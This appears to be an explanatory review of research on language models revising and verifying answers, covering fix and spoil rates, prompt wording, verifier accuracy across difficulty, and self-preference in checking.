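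On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-4 Turbo fixed 50% of its errors when revising, while GPT-3.5 Turbo fixed 21%. The two models changed similar shares of their correct answers to wrong ones (12% for GPT-4 Turbo and 10% for GPT-3.5 Turbo). Revision still lowered GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy by two points, from 84.3%, and raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's slightly, from 65.3%. Across the study's six tests, revision improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on five and GPT-4 Turbo's on two.

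Yang and colleagues propose a "relative self-correction score" to remove the effect of starting accuracy, but it removes only part of it. The score is above 50% when accuracy rises and below 50% when it falls, so GPT-3.5 Turbo still scores higher on MMLU, 50.7% to 42.7%.

A stronger model can also gain from revision. On GSM8K, revision raised the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 from 90.7% to 92.7%. The model corrected 48% of its wrong answers, slightly more than the 8-billion-parameter version's 45%, and changed 2.7% of its right answers to wrong ones, about a third of the smaller version's 8.3%.

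### Easy checks and expert questions

Stav and colleagues found the lowest spoil rates on satisfiability puzzles. Each puzzle has a list of conditions such as "x1 is true or x2 is false", and the model must set every variable to true or false so that all the conditions hold. Finding a solution can take a long search, but checking one only requires going through the list. Answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, can't be checked this way. The rates below are for its text-only multiple-choice questions.

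| Model | Puzzles: fix rate | Puzzles: spoil rate | Exam: fix rate | Exam: spoil rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% | 6% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 0.5% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | 0.7% | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 100% | 0% | 16% | 27% |

In this table, "Gemini Pro" refers to Gemini 3 Pro Preview for the puzzles and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro for the exam, because Google withdrew the preview during the study. The preview solved 97% of the puzzles on its first attempt, and the break-even ratio at that accuracy is 32. Revision still helped because the model didn't change any correct answers to wrong ones. Its 100% fix rate is based on at most seven puzzles.

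Revision also raised every model's accuracy on the exam, despite the spoil rates. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 22 right answers out of 200 and spoiled 17 of them, but it fixed 22 of its 178 wrong answers, so its accuracy rose from 11% to 13.5%. A model with so few right answers can gain by changing its answers almost at random. Some of Haiku's original right answers may have been lucky guesses, which would help to explain why it changed so many of them. Only DeepSeek V3.1 and Flash Lite improved on the exam by more than chance would readily explain.

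To test whether ease of checking matters more generally, Stav and colleagues had two language models rate the 23 kinds of task in BBEH. Tasks rated easier to check tended to gain more from revision (rank correlation 0.65), as did tasks that needed more reasoning (0.54). Revision raised scores by about 13 points on puzzles about who is lying and lowered them by about four on film recommendations. The pattern has exceptions, such as logic grid puzzles, which gained the most (16 points) despite a fairly low rating for ease of checking.

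The word games have no single right answer, so Stav and colleagues counted how often each model changed its move. In Codenames, where a player gives one-word clues to a set of target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 99% of its clues, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Flash Lite also changed most of its clues (85%), but its score rose from 1.20 to 1.29.

### Prompts that presume a mistake

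Early results on self-revision were mostly discouraging. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered questions, criticised their answers and answered again. After one round, GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5% on GSM8K and from 82.0% to 79.5% on a test of common-sense questions. GPT-3.5 lost less than a point on GSM8K but fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on the common-sense questions, so it must have changed at least 49% of its correct answers there to wrong ones.

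Huang and colleagues reported only totals for GPT-4 in this first round, but these limit how many answers it could have fixed or spoiled. Reitich calculates that 191 of GPT-4's 200 mathematics answers were right before revision and 183 after it. Since only nine were wrong at first, GPT-4 fixed at most nine and spoiled between eight and 17 of its correct answers, a spoil rate of between 4% and 9%.

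Earlier studies had reported large gains from revision on the same kinds of question. Huang and colleagues traced these gains to the use of an answer key. The earlier researchers had used the key to stop revision once an answer was right, so the model could not change a correct answer to a wrong one. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on the common-sense questions with the key, but fell to 38.1% without it.

The prompt may also have caused some of the losses. The main prompt for the mathematics problems was "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." A person given this instruction would reasonably assume that there were problems to find. A model that has learned to follow instructions may likewise criticise the answer whether or not it deserves criticism, and then change the answer to fit the criticism. Huang and colleagues suggest that the follow-up prompt can bias a model towards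 another option, especially when the wrong options look relevant to the question.

The more neutral prompts tested in the same paper also lowered accuracy, so neutral wording doesn't guarantee a low spoil rate. GPT-4 Turbo started at 91.5% on GSM8K and scored between 88.0% and 91.0% after one round of revision, depending on which of three prompts it received. Llama 2 fell from 62.0% to 58.0% when the prompt asked it to verify whether its answer was correct, and to 43.5% when the prompt stated that the answer could be either correct or incorrect. On the common-sense questions, the first of these two prompts lowered accuracy more than the second.

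Yang and colleagues measured how the wording of a follow-up prompt changes both rates. They had Llama 3 8B revise its answers on three tests, using three different prompts. The break-even accuracies in the table are calculated from their average rates.

| Follow-up | Fix rate | Spoil rate | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question again | 29% | 9% | 76% |
| A remark that the answer is probably right | 15% | 4% | 79% |
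| "Are you sure?" and a request to reconsider | 49% | 32% | 60% |

The rate at which models fix wrong answers and the rate at which they spoil right ones rise and fall together, just as a stricter filter catches more errors but also discards more correct answers. The "Are you sure?" prompt led models to fix the most errors, but it would lower the accuracy of a model that was already right more than about 60% of the time. When more of the examples in the prompt showed a model keeping a right answer, Llama 3 8B spoiled fewer right answers but also fixed fewer wrong ones.

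Training can make a model extremely strict with its own answers. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, only on examples of wrong answers being corrected. On yes-or-no questions, it then reversed almost every answer, fixing 98.9% of its wrong answers and spoiling 98.7% of its right ones. When the training examples included both right answers to keep and wrong ones to fix, the model fixed 58% and spoiled 16%. With ordinary training on the same questions, it fixed 43% and spoiled 24%. The mixed training was better than ordinary training on both rates, which a change in strictness alone cannot achieve.

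*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) repeated the comparison of prompts with 11 openly available models. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about a passage, then revised those same first answers under each of five instructions. All five instructions lowered average accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it least. Stronger encouragement to switch made the models change more additional answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

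In Zhang's wider set of 29 models and three tests, revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test. It also produced large gains, some from very low starting points. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, despite changing 19% of its correct answers to wrong ones. Yang and colleagues had measured its predecessor at 71% before any revision, so Zhang's test setup may have lowered the accuracy of the first answers.

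Other material in the prompt can raise the spoil rate too. Reitich had the model Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them (8%) when it saw only its own program, and 100 (28%) when it also saw material from a second model. Because every program worked at the start, the experiment did not test whether the extra material helps fix broken ones.

In their critique prompt for BBEH, Stav and colleagues told the model not to assume the answer was right or wrong, and to write "No errors found" if it found none. This may partly explain why their results are better than those from 2023, but the models and questions also differ.

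Huang and colleagues also argue that revision can seem to help only because the second prompt describes the task better than the first, a criticism that applies to the satisfiability puzzles. In one earlier study, a model had to write a text that used 20 to 30 given concepts. When Huang and colleagues repeated this with GPT-3.5, revision raised the share of concepts covered from 53% to 61%. When they changed the first prompt to include an instruction to use all the concepts, the model covered 82% before revising and 75% after.

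In the puzzle experiment, the first prompt told the model to satisfy every condition, but only the second told it to check them one by one. Stav and colleagues took care not to add new facts about the puzzle in the second prompt, but asking for the same check in the first prompt might have produced some of the improvement. They also did not compare revision with other uses of the extra computation. In Huang and colleagues' tests, taking the most common of three answers to each question raised GPT-3.5's score on GSM8K from 76.7% to 82.5%.

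### Do weaker models fix more of their errors?

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, reports that stronger models fix a smaller share of their own mistakes, and calls this an "accuracy-correction paradox". Li gave three models 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems, collected their wrong answers and asked each model to check and correct its own.

| Model | Right at first | Errors | Fixed | Fix rate | 95% interval |
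|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 5 | 16.7% | 6–35% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 45 | 26.8% | 20–34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 43 | 29.1% | 22–37% |

The sample is too small to support the claim. DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 errors, and three more fixes would have given it the same rate as GPT-3.5 Turbo. If its true fix rate were 28%, the combined rate of the other two models, it would still fix five or fewer of 30 errors about 12% of the time. Li acknowledges that the small number of errors limits the result, but *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) repeats it as a general finding about weaker and stronger models.

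Li's results for repeated attempts are stronger evidence of a difference between models. With up to three rounds of checking and re-solving, GPT-3.5 Turbo corrected 114 of its 168 errors and Claude 3 Haiku 90 of 148, while DeepSeek-Chat corrected only six of 30. This gap is too large to be due to chance, but the models were revising answers to different questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo's errors included many on problems that DeepSeek-Chat had solved at the first attempt, and those errors were probably easier to correct.

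Li gives a similar explanation, that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors. GPT-3.5 Turbo classified 62% of its own mistakes as calculation slips, while DeepSeek-Chat classified 22% of its own that way. A fair test of which model revises better would give every model the same wrong answers.

Other studies show no consistent relation between a model's strength and its fix rate. GPT-4 Turbo fixed a smaller share of its errors than GPT-3.5 Turbo on GSM8K but more than twice the share on MMLU. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had nearly the highest fix rate of its group on multiple-choice BBEH and the lowest on the open-ended part. Li also tested revision only on wrong answers, so the study has no spoil rate and can't be used to determine which of the three models should revise their answers.

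The evidence that stronger models spoil more right answers is similarly thin. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), more capable models gave up right answers more often when the feedback addressed only the outcome, not the reasoning. The test used 20 right answers per model, so each one a model gave up raised its spoil rate by five percentage points. The spoil rates of the two Gemini models suggest the opposite trend.

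### Errors shown as someone else's

A model may fail to fix a mistake because it lacks the knowledge to do so or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by putting the same error, such as a claim that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model then continued writing.

Tsui calculates a model's "blind spot" by dividing its success rate on errors in its own reply by its success rate on the same errors in the user's message, then subtracting the result from 1. If a model recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 28% of its own, its blind spot is 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 openly available models that don't reason at length. This figure is relative to how well the models did on the user's errors, so it is not the share of their own errors that they missed.

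The effect on natural mistakes may be much smaller. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them to the models as the user's errors. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, or they may have failed to use it both when the error was in their own answer and when it was in the user's message.

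The finding also applies less directly to the revision experiments. Tsui's models could carry on from an error without being asked to check it. Stav and colleagues put the first answer into a new prompt, labelled as a "proposed" solution or answer, which is closer to showing it as someone else's and may have helped their models find mistakes.

Tsui found that adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Models trained to reason at length, which often write such words unprompted, had little or no blind spot. One of them, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, recovered from 92% of the errors in its own mathematics and 89% of those in the user's.

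Every example in Tsui's test contained an error, so we can't tell how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) reports how often a version of OLMo 3 expressed doubt after both correct and incorrect reasoning, before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. The training made the model slightly more likely to write words of doubt after correct reasoning, from 34.7% of cases to 37.8%. The study's figures imply a much larger rise after reasoning that contained an error, from about 57% to 78%. The model's ability to tell right reasoning from wrong (d′) nearly doubled, from 0.57 to 1.09, and its cutoff moved towards doubting more.

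Long reasoning sometimes leads a model to change its answer as well as express doubt about it. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) examined 80 cases in which a reasoning model had a right answer to a competition mathematics problem but gave a wrong one when it had more room to think. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered the right answer and dropped it. In one, it correctly counted 220 possibilities, then reasoned that it might have counted some of them twice and changed its answer to 198.

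## Why right answers to hard problems get rejected

A model can also reject a right answer that another model wrote. It works through the problem, makes a mistake, gets a different answer and judges the other model's answer wrong. Zhou and colleagues studied when this happens, using 15 models that each acted as both solver and verifier.

The models were GPT-4o and 14 openly available ones with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They answered 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks covering mathematics, factual knowledge and reasoning about short texts. Each model tried every problem 64 times, and the average share of right answers measured how easy the problem was. Each verifier then judged up to eight answers per problem from every solver, half of them right where possible. It was given the problem and the proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and wrote an assessment ending in a verdict of correct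 or incorrect.

### Comparing with a wrong answer

Loss rates rose with difficulty in all three subject areas, while catch rates showed no consistent trend. In one example from the paper, GPT-4o checked a small model's solution to a probability problem. Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to Alice's. The problem asks for the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. Bob chooses from six balls, and the bags end up the same if he picks either of the two that match. The probability is 2/6, or 1/3, as the small model had found. GPT-4o counted only one particular ball as a correct pick, gave the probability as 1/5 and rejected the solution.

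To see how common this was, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini read GPT-4o's assessments. On hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution. The share was lower on easier problems. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. A verifier that rejects a right answer and then offers its own will almost always offer a wrong one, so the mistake could have accompanied the rejection without causing it.

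This does not explain the remaining 60% or so of wrongful rejections on hard problems. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, found that they occasionally rejected correct solutions to competition problems because the notation or derivation was unusual.

Some of the other rejections may have been reasonable. Zhou and colleagues counted an answer as right whenever its final result was right, even if the reasoning was poor. Random guessing on a four-option question would give about 16 right answers in 64 attempts, so many of the "right" answers to very hard questions may have been lucky guesses. The verifiers had instructions to identify any mistakes, and a verifier that followed them could reject a lucky guess for good reason.

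The answer key is also debatable in places. In one question, the premise is that platypuses are mammals, and the task is to decide whether it follows that they are reptiles. The answer in the key is "uncertain", since nothing in the text rules out an animal being both. Qwen2.5-72B judged the correct answer to be "no" and rejected a solution that matched the key.

A simple model shows what would happen if a verifier always worked by comparison. Suppose it solves a question with probability p and accepts only answers that match its own. If the question has n options and wrong choices are spread evenly among them, then:

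loss rate = 1 − p

catch rate = 1 − (1 − p)/(n − 1)

A verifier that checks answers against its own, and always gets three-option questions wrong, would reject every right answer. It would also accept half of the wrong ones, because its own wrong choice would match the solver's half the time. Its balanced accuracy would be 25%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Zhou and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why verifiers scored below 50% on hard questions about texts, some of which had only three options. With ten options, the same verifier would score about 44%.

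Supplying the correct answer should remove this cause of wrongful rejection, but models don't always use the answer they are given. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that models acting as judges often failed to follow a supplied answer that conflicted with what they had learned in training. The test used deliberately false answers, so the result may not hold when the supplied answer is correct.

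### Mistakes that are easy to follow

In mathematics, where a wrong answer could be almost any number, a verifier that always compared the solver's answer with its own would catch nearly every mistake. Qwen2.5-72B can't have done this most of the time, since it caught only 17% of Qwen3-32B's wrong solutions, against 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's. Both figures cover only problems that every solver got wrong at least once, so the gap doesn't simply reflect strong solvers failing on harder problems.

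In one of the paper's examples, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B caught one solver's error but missed another's. Two people each choose one of the first six primes at random, and the question is how likely their sum is to be even. The sum is even if both choose 2 (1 case in 36) or both choose odd primes (25 in 36), so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, but then added those with an odd sum and concluded that the probability was 1. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction and calculated 13/18. GPT-4o omitted the case where both people choose 2 and answered 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B omitted the same case when checking this answer and accepted it, although it had solved the problem correctly when checking Llama's.

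GPT-4.1-mini checked the wrong solutions for contradictions, basic mathematical slips and missing final answers, and these surface errors became rarer as solvers got stronger. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* supports the idea that models accept wrong answers more often when they are plausible. In that 2026 study, a model accepted 31% of wrong answers that were close to the right one, 11% of those that were easier to spot and 2% of unrelated ones. It accepted at least 97% of right answers throughout. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* likewise found that models miss small errors in nearly correct solutions.

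Part of the fall from 68% to 17% could come from mistakes in the answer keys. If a key is wrong, a strong solver's correct answer counts as an error, and a verifier that accepts it appears to have missed that error. Such cases would make up a larger share of a strong solver's recorded errors than of a weak solver's, because the strong solver makes fewer real ones. Zhou and colleagues rechecked answers that their scoring program had marked wrong, but they used the same key.

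Solver strength also matters for fine-tuned judges. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that most judges trained on current models' answers had difficulty judging answers from newer models, but less difficulty with those from older models.

### When a stronger verifier helps

Overall, models that were better at solving problems were also better at judging solutions, but the benefit depended on difficulty. On problems that the models solved 40% to 50% of the time, balanced accuracy rose steadily but fairly slowly with the verifier's solving ability. In mathematics, Qwen3-32B solved about 80% of these problems and had a balanced accuracy of about 75%, while a model that solved about half of them reached about 70%.

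On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off as verifiers became stronger. Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of the problems in one hard group and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both judged solutions with a balanced accuracy of about 70%. On hard questions in the other two subjects, stronger verifiers did no better than weaker ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a verifier needs a certain level of ability on such problems before its judgements become reliable, and that none of their models had reached it.

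On the easiest problems, solving ability no longer distinguished the better verifiers from the worse ones. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of these problems, but their balanced accuracies as verifiers differed by about ten points. A model that can solve a problem can still accept a wrong solution to it, as in the example with the primes.

### Accuracy after filtering

Weaker solvers make mistakes that are easier to spot, so filtering helps them more. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o filter the answers of two of Google's Gemma models on 181 fairly easy mathematics problems. Gemma2-9B was 10.3 percentage points less accurate than Gemma2-27B before filtering, but only 2.5 points less accurate among the answers that GPT-4o kept. The gap narrowed more than usual here. Over all the problems in a subject, filtering mostly closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weaker solver and a stronger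 one.

The measure is precision averaged over problems, so it doesn't directly penalise a filter for discarding right answers. If the filter rejected all 64 answers to a problem, Zhou and colleagues used the solver's unfiltered accuracy instead.

A cheaper filter can sometimes replace GPT-4o, but mostly where neither helps much. Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o improved accuracy by nearly the same amount, about ten points at most, on the easiest problems, on the hardest ones and on answers from strong solvers. With the strongest solver on questions about texts, Qwen2.5-7B caught more of the mistakes than GPT-4o, although both caught less than half. GPT-4o still had slightly higher balanced accuracy because it rejected fewer right answers.

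### Newer verifiers

Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, but Zhou and colleagues also tested some larger and more capable ones. They tested Qwen3-235B only on mathematics, where loss rates still rose with difficulty and catch rates still fell as solvers got stronger. Both patterns also held for two Qwen3 models that reason at length, but these models caught more mistakes on easier problems, which the others had not done consistently. Changing the prompt, including telling the verifier to solve the problem first, didn't alter the main patterns.

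No one seems to have repeated the full experiment with the models of 2026, but several studies test parts of it. *Hard2Verify* had models judge 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent competition problems. Its published scores imply that Qwen2.5-72B caught about 32% of the wrong solutions and rejected about 9% of the right ones. The scores are consistent with two results for GPT-5, which either caught 86% and rejected 6%, or caught 94% and rejected 14%. GPT-5's discrimination (d′) is about 2.6 in either case, compared with 0.8 for Qwen2.5-72B.

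A newer verifier can therefore help a great deal on hard problems. This is consistent with the plateau Zhou and colleagues found, because their "hard" problems were hard for models from 2024 and early 2025. A model that can solve those problems may be past the threshold the paper describes.

Results are less encouraging for more advanced mathematics. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models judge 888 undergraduate- and doctoral-level proofs that experts had already marked. The table shows how often each model's own proofs of undergraduate problems were right, and how it performed as a verifier. The last column is calculated from the published rates using the signal-detection formula.

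| Verifier | Own proofs right | Catch rate | Loss rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 64.5% | 73.3% | 21.1% | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0% | 37.9% | 3.6% | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 70.6% | 21.9% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.0% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.5% | 49.0% | 6.0% | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.0% | 55.2% | 8.5% | 1.5 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 27.0% | 38.7% | 4.8% | 1.4 |

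GPT-5.5 caught more flawed proofs than GPT-5.2 and rejected fewer valid ones. Compared with the other models, though, it was mainly stricter. If Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a much weaker prover, could be made strict enough to reject 21% of valid proofs, the formula predicts that it would catch about 72% of flawed ones, almost the same share as GPT-5.5. This prediction assumes equal spread, which nobody has checked here. When choosing proofs, Kong and colleagues favoured those on which Intern's repeated verdicts disagreed, so all these rates describe proofs that are unusually hard to judge.

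On a subset of doctoral-level problems, GPT-5.5 rejected 47% of the valid proofs and DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected 32%, both well above their overall rates. Most other models did not reject valid proofs noticeably more often than they did overall. Models that were better at proving these problems caught more flawed proofs (rank correlation 0.78). They also tended to reject more valid ones (0.49), but this second correlation could be chance because there were only 11 entries, two of them GPT-5.5 at different settings.

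GPT-5.5's wrongful rejections had a different cause from GPT-4o's. Kong and colleagues attributed 94 of the 95 to over-strictness, such as treating a conventional omission or a harmless notation choice as a serious error. A proof has no final number to check, so a verifier has to decide how much detail is enough.

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer advantage for the strongest models on competition proofs. On average, four smaller open models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did. The two groups' rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points, so the stronger models were not just stricter. One of the smaller models, GPT-OSS-120B, sometimes repeated a flawed step and approved it, or filled in a gap in the proof without reporting it.

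The prompt mattered more than the choice of model. Prompting models to grade proofs strictly, step by step, made them reject many correct ones and lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) proposes a way to limit such rejections. One stage lists possible errors in a solution, and a second stage checks each one separately. The system rejects the solution only if the second stage confirms that at least one error is real and serious. A long list could still lead the system to reject a correct solution. If the second stage had a 2% chance of wrongly confirming each false alarm, independently of the others, a correct solution with ten false alarms would have an 18% chance of rejection.

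Outside mathematics, *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on whether a model had called the right software tools in the right order. On the hardest requests, when the judges had no reference answer, all six agreed with the scoring program between 77% and 82% of the time, from a 20-billion-parameter model up to GPT-5.4. These scores don't separate catch rates from loss rates. The benchmark made requests harder by wording them more vaguely while keeping the same reference answer, so some of the disagreement may come from judges accepting a reasonable plan that the reference didn't include.

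## Checking one's own work and checking another model's

A model may be a poor judge of a wrong answer because it or a closely related model wrote it. Lu and colleagues tested this by having models judge their own answers, answers from other models in the same family (a series of related models of different sizes, such as Llama 3), and answers from models in other families. Models gained least from checking their own answers, and the models best at solving problems gained no more from doing so than the others.

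The study covers 37 openly available models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Of these, 21 have had post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and sometimes to reason at length. The other 16 are base models, which have only learned to predict text. Most of the results on checking come from the post-trained models. The four "DeepSeek" models are Qwen models trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, so some pairs from "different families" are close relatives. This probably makes the difference between the settings look smaller than it is.

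The models answered nine sets of questions. Two contain mathematics problems (GSM8K and the harder AIME competition), and four test science, common sense or general knowledge. The other three contain generated puzzles: Sudoku grids with 12 empty cells, products of two small matrices, and satisfiability puzzles. The checking prompt gave the verifier the role of a teacher marking a student's answer, so a model was not told when it was checking its own work.

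### Verifier gain

Lu and colleagues compare pairs of models by verifier gain, which is precision after filtering minus the solver's accuracy. Suppose a solver gets 80 of 100 answers right, and two verifiers check them:

| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers kept | 78 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Wrong answers kept | 18 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Correct verdicts | 80 | 80 |
| Precision | 81.3% | 94.1% |
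| Verifier gain | 1.3 points | 14.1 points |
| Attempts per accepted answer | 1.04 | 1.47 |

Verifiers A and B are both 80% accurate, but A is nearly useless and B is very helpful. This is why Lu and colleagues advise against choosing a verifier by its accuracy.

Verifier gain also predicts what happens when a system keeps asking the solver for new answers until the verifier accepts one. On each attempt, B has a 64% chance of accepting a right answer and a 4% chance of accepting a wrong one. Otherwise it rejects the answer and the solver tries again, with the same chances. The accepted answer is therefore right 64 times out of 68, however many attempts it takes. B also rejects a right answer on 16% of attempts, but this only increases the number of attempts needed.

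The calculation treats all questions as equally hard. If the solver never gets a question right, new attempts only give its wrong answers more chances to pass the verifier, so the actual gain is often smaller than predicted. Lu and colleagues checked the prediction on 144 pairs of models, allowing up to ten attempts per question. Predicted and actual gains correlated more strongly at ten attempts than at three. Verifier gain thus seems to rank pairs well, though a correlation doesn't show that it predicts the size of the gain accurately.

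### Lenient with themselves and their relatives

Larger verifiers consistently rejected fewer correct answers, but their acceptance of wrong answers was much more erratic and often rose with size. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and from other models in the same family, but slightly fewer from other families. GPT-4 made the opposite error in 2023, discarding about a quarter of the correct paths on its own lists.

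Post-training had a similar effect. Lu and colleagues compared Qwen base models with their post-trained versions, which were much better at solving problems. When checking their own answers, the post-trained models rejected fewer right answers but accepted more wrong ones, and their verifier gain fell. Their gain from checking answers from other model families rose, especially for the newer Qwen3 models.

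Some of this would happen without any bias. A stronger model checking its own work is also a stronger solver, and strong solvers make mistakes that are harder to spot. But this can't easily explain why larger DeepSeek verifiers tended to accept more wrong answers from other models in the family. The largest was judging only smaller models, whose mistakes should have been easier to catch.

Lu and colleagues propose that verifiers favour solutions that resemble their own. They converted the solutions of 12 models into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and used these to measure how similar each pair of models was. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers more similar to them, and the gain across families was smaller for similar pairs. A second measure, based on how predictable the verifier found the solver's text, showed the same pattern. Neither measure fully isolates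 a preference for familiar reasoning, since two strong models will also produce similar solutions just by getting most questions right.

Another possible explanation for the small gains for Qwen3 and DeepSeek is that reasoning models already check their work while solving. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". At least one appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already removed the mistakes it can recognise, those left for a second check by the same model will mostly be ones it can't recognise. The evidence for this explanation is a comparison of only four families, based on a crude word search. An experiment that suppressed the checking during solving would be a better test.

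### Does self-checking improve with scale?

An earlier study, *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), seems to contradict this. It found that models trained with more computation were better able to improve their answers by checking them. It measured the improvement by the "generation-verification gap", which is the accuracy of the answers that pass a check minus the accuracy of all the answers.

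In their illustration, a babysitter earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. A model gives five answers, three of which are right ($10). The check accepts two right answers and one wrong one, so accuracy rises from 60% to 66.7% and the gap is 6.7 points. With yes-or-no verdicts, the gap is almost the same as verifier gain, except that Song and colleagues calculate it for each question and then average, so a hard question keeps its full weight even if the verifier rejects most of the answers to it.

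The *relative* gap, which divides the gap by the room for improvement, grew steadily with training computation, but only with certain ways of asking for a verdict, such as having the model reason and then give a score. The plain gap showed no similar trend. Very small models generally gained nothing from checking themselves.

Lu and colleagues attribute the two studies' different results to the age of the models. Song and colleagues tested only base models from older families. In Lu and colleagues' own data, too, the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families gained more from checking their own answers than Qwen3 and DeepSeek did.

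The choice of measure probably explains part of the disagreement as well. Consider a verifier that always catches 50% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones:

| Solver's accuracy | Precision after filtering | Plain gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65.5% | 15.5 points | 31% |
| 90% | 94.5% | 4.5 points | 45% |

The plain gap shrinks and the relative gap grows even though the verifier is exactly as good as before. So a rising relative gap is weak evidence that models are getting better at checking, and a falling verifier gain is weak evidence that they are getting worse.

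Song and colleagues varied the solver and the verifier separately, using four sizes of Qwen-2. The table gives the plain gap on GSM8K, in percentage points, when the verifier reasoned before scoring each answer.

| Solver | Checked by 0.5B | Checked by 1.5B | Checked by 7B | Checked by 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.6 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 21.6 |
| 1.5B | 0.1 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 15.1 |
| 7B | −1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
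| 72B | −3.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

For any given solver, the largest verifier helped most, so checking improved with scale here. The 72-billion-parameter model gained only 2.3 points from checking itself, but smaller models checking its answers did even worse. The table shows no special penalty for models judging their own work. Such a penalty may be small in base models, or hard to see when all the verifiers come from the same model family.

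Both studies found, as Stav and colleagues did, that the kind of question matters. Song and colleagues' Qwen-2 models gained less than one point from checking answers to factual questions. On small Sudoku puzzles, the largest Qwen-2 model's accuracy rose from 8.8% to about 26%, while the smaller models gained essentially nothing. Lu and colleagues found larger gains on mathematics and logic puzzles than on questions that depend on knowledge.

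Rejecting right answers can matter again when developers train a model on the answers it accepts. Song and colleagues repeated this cycle several times, and the gap nearly vanished after two or three rounds. The models also became less likely to produce at least one right answer in a large number of attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that the models may have failed to recognise rare right answers, so training gradually removed these from their output.

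### Favouritism or the same blind spot?

Jin and colleagues compared more directly how models judge their own mistakes and those of other models. Each of six small vision models judged wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how easy each model's errors were to accept, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the verifier had written it. For example, a model that accepted 60% of comparable mistakes by other models would accept about 78% to 93% of its own.

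This could happen without favouritism, because a verifier that misreads an image the same way twice will agree with itself. When the models answered the same questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, they gave the same or a compatible answer 79% of the time. This is still a serious problem for a system that relies on self-checking. In a five-round loop of checking and revising, the models corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of their initially wrong answers, depending on the test set.

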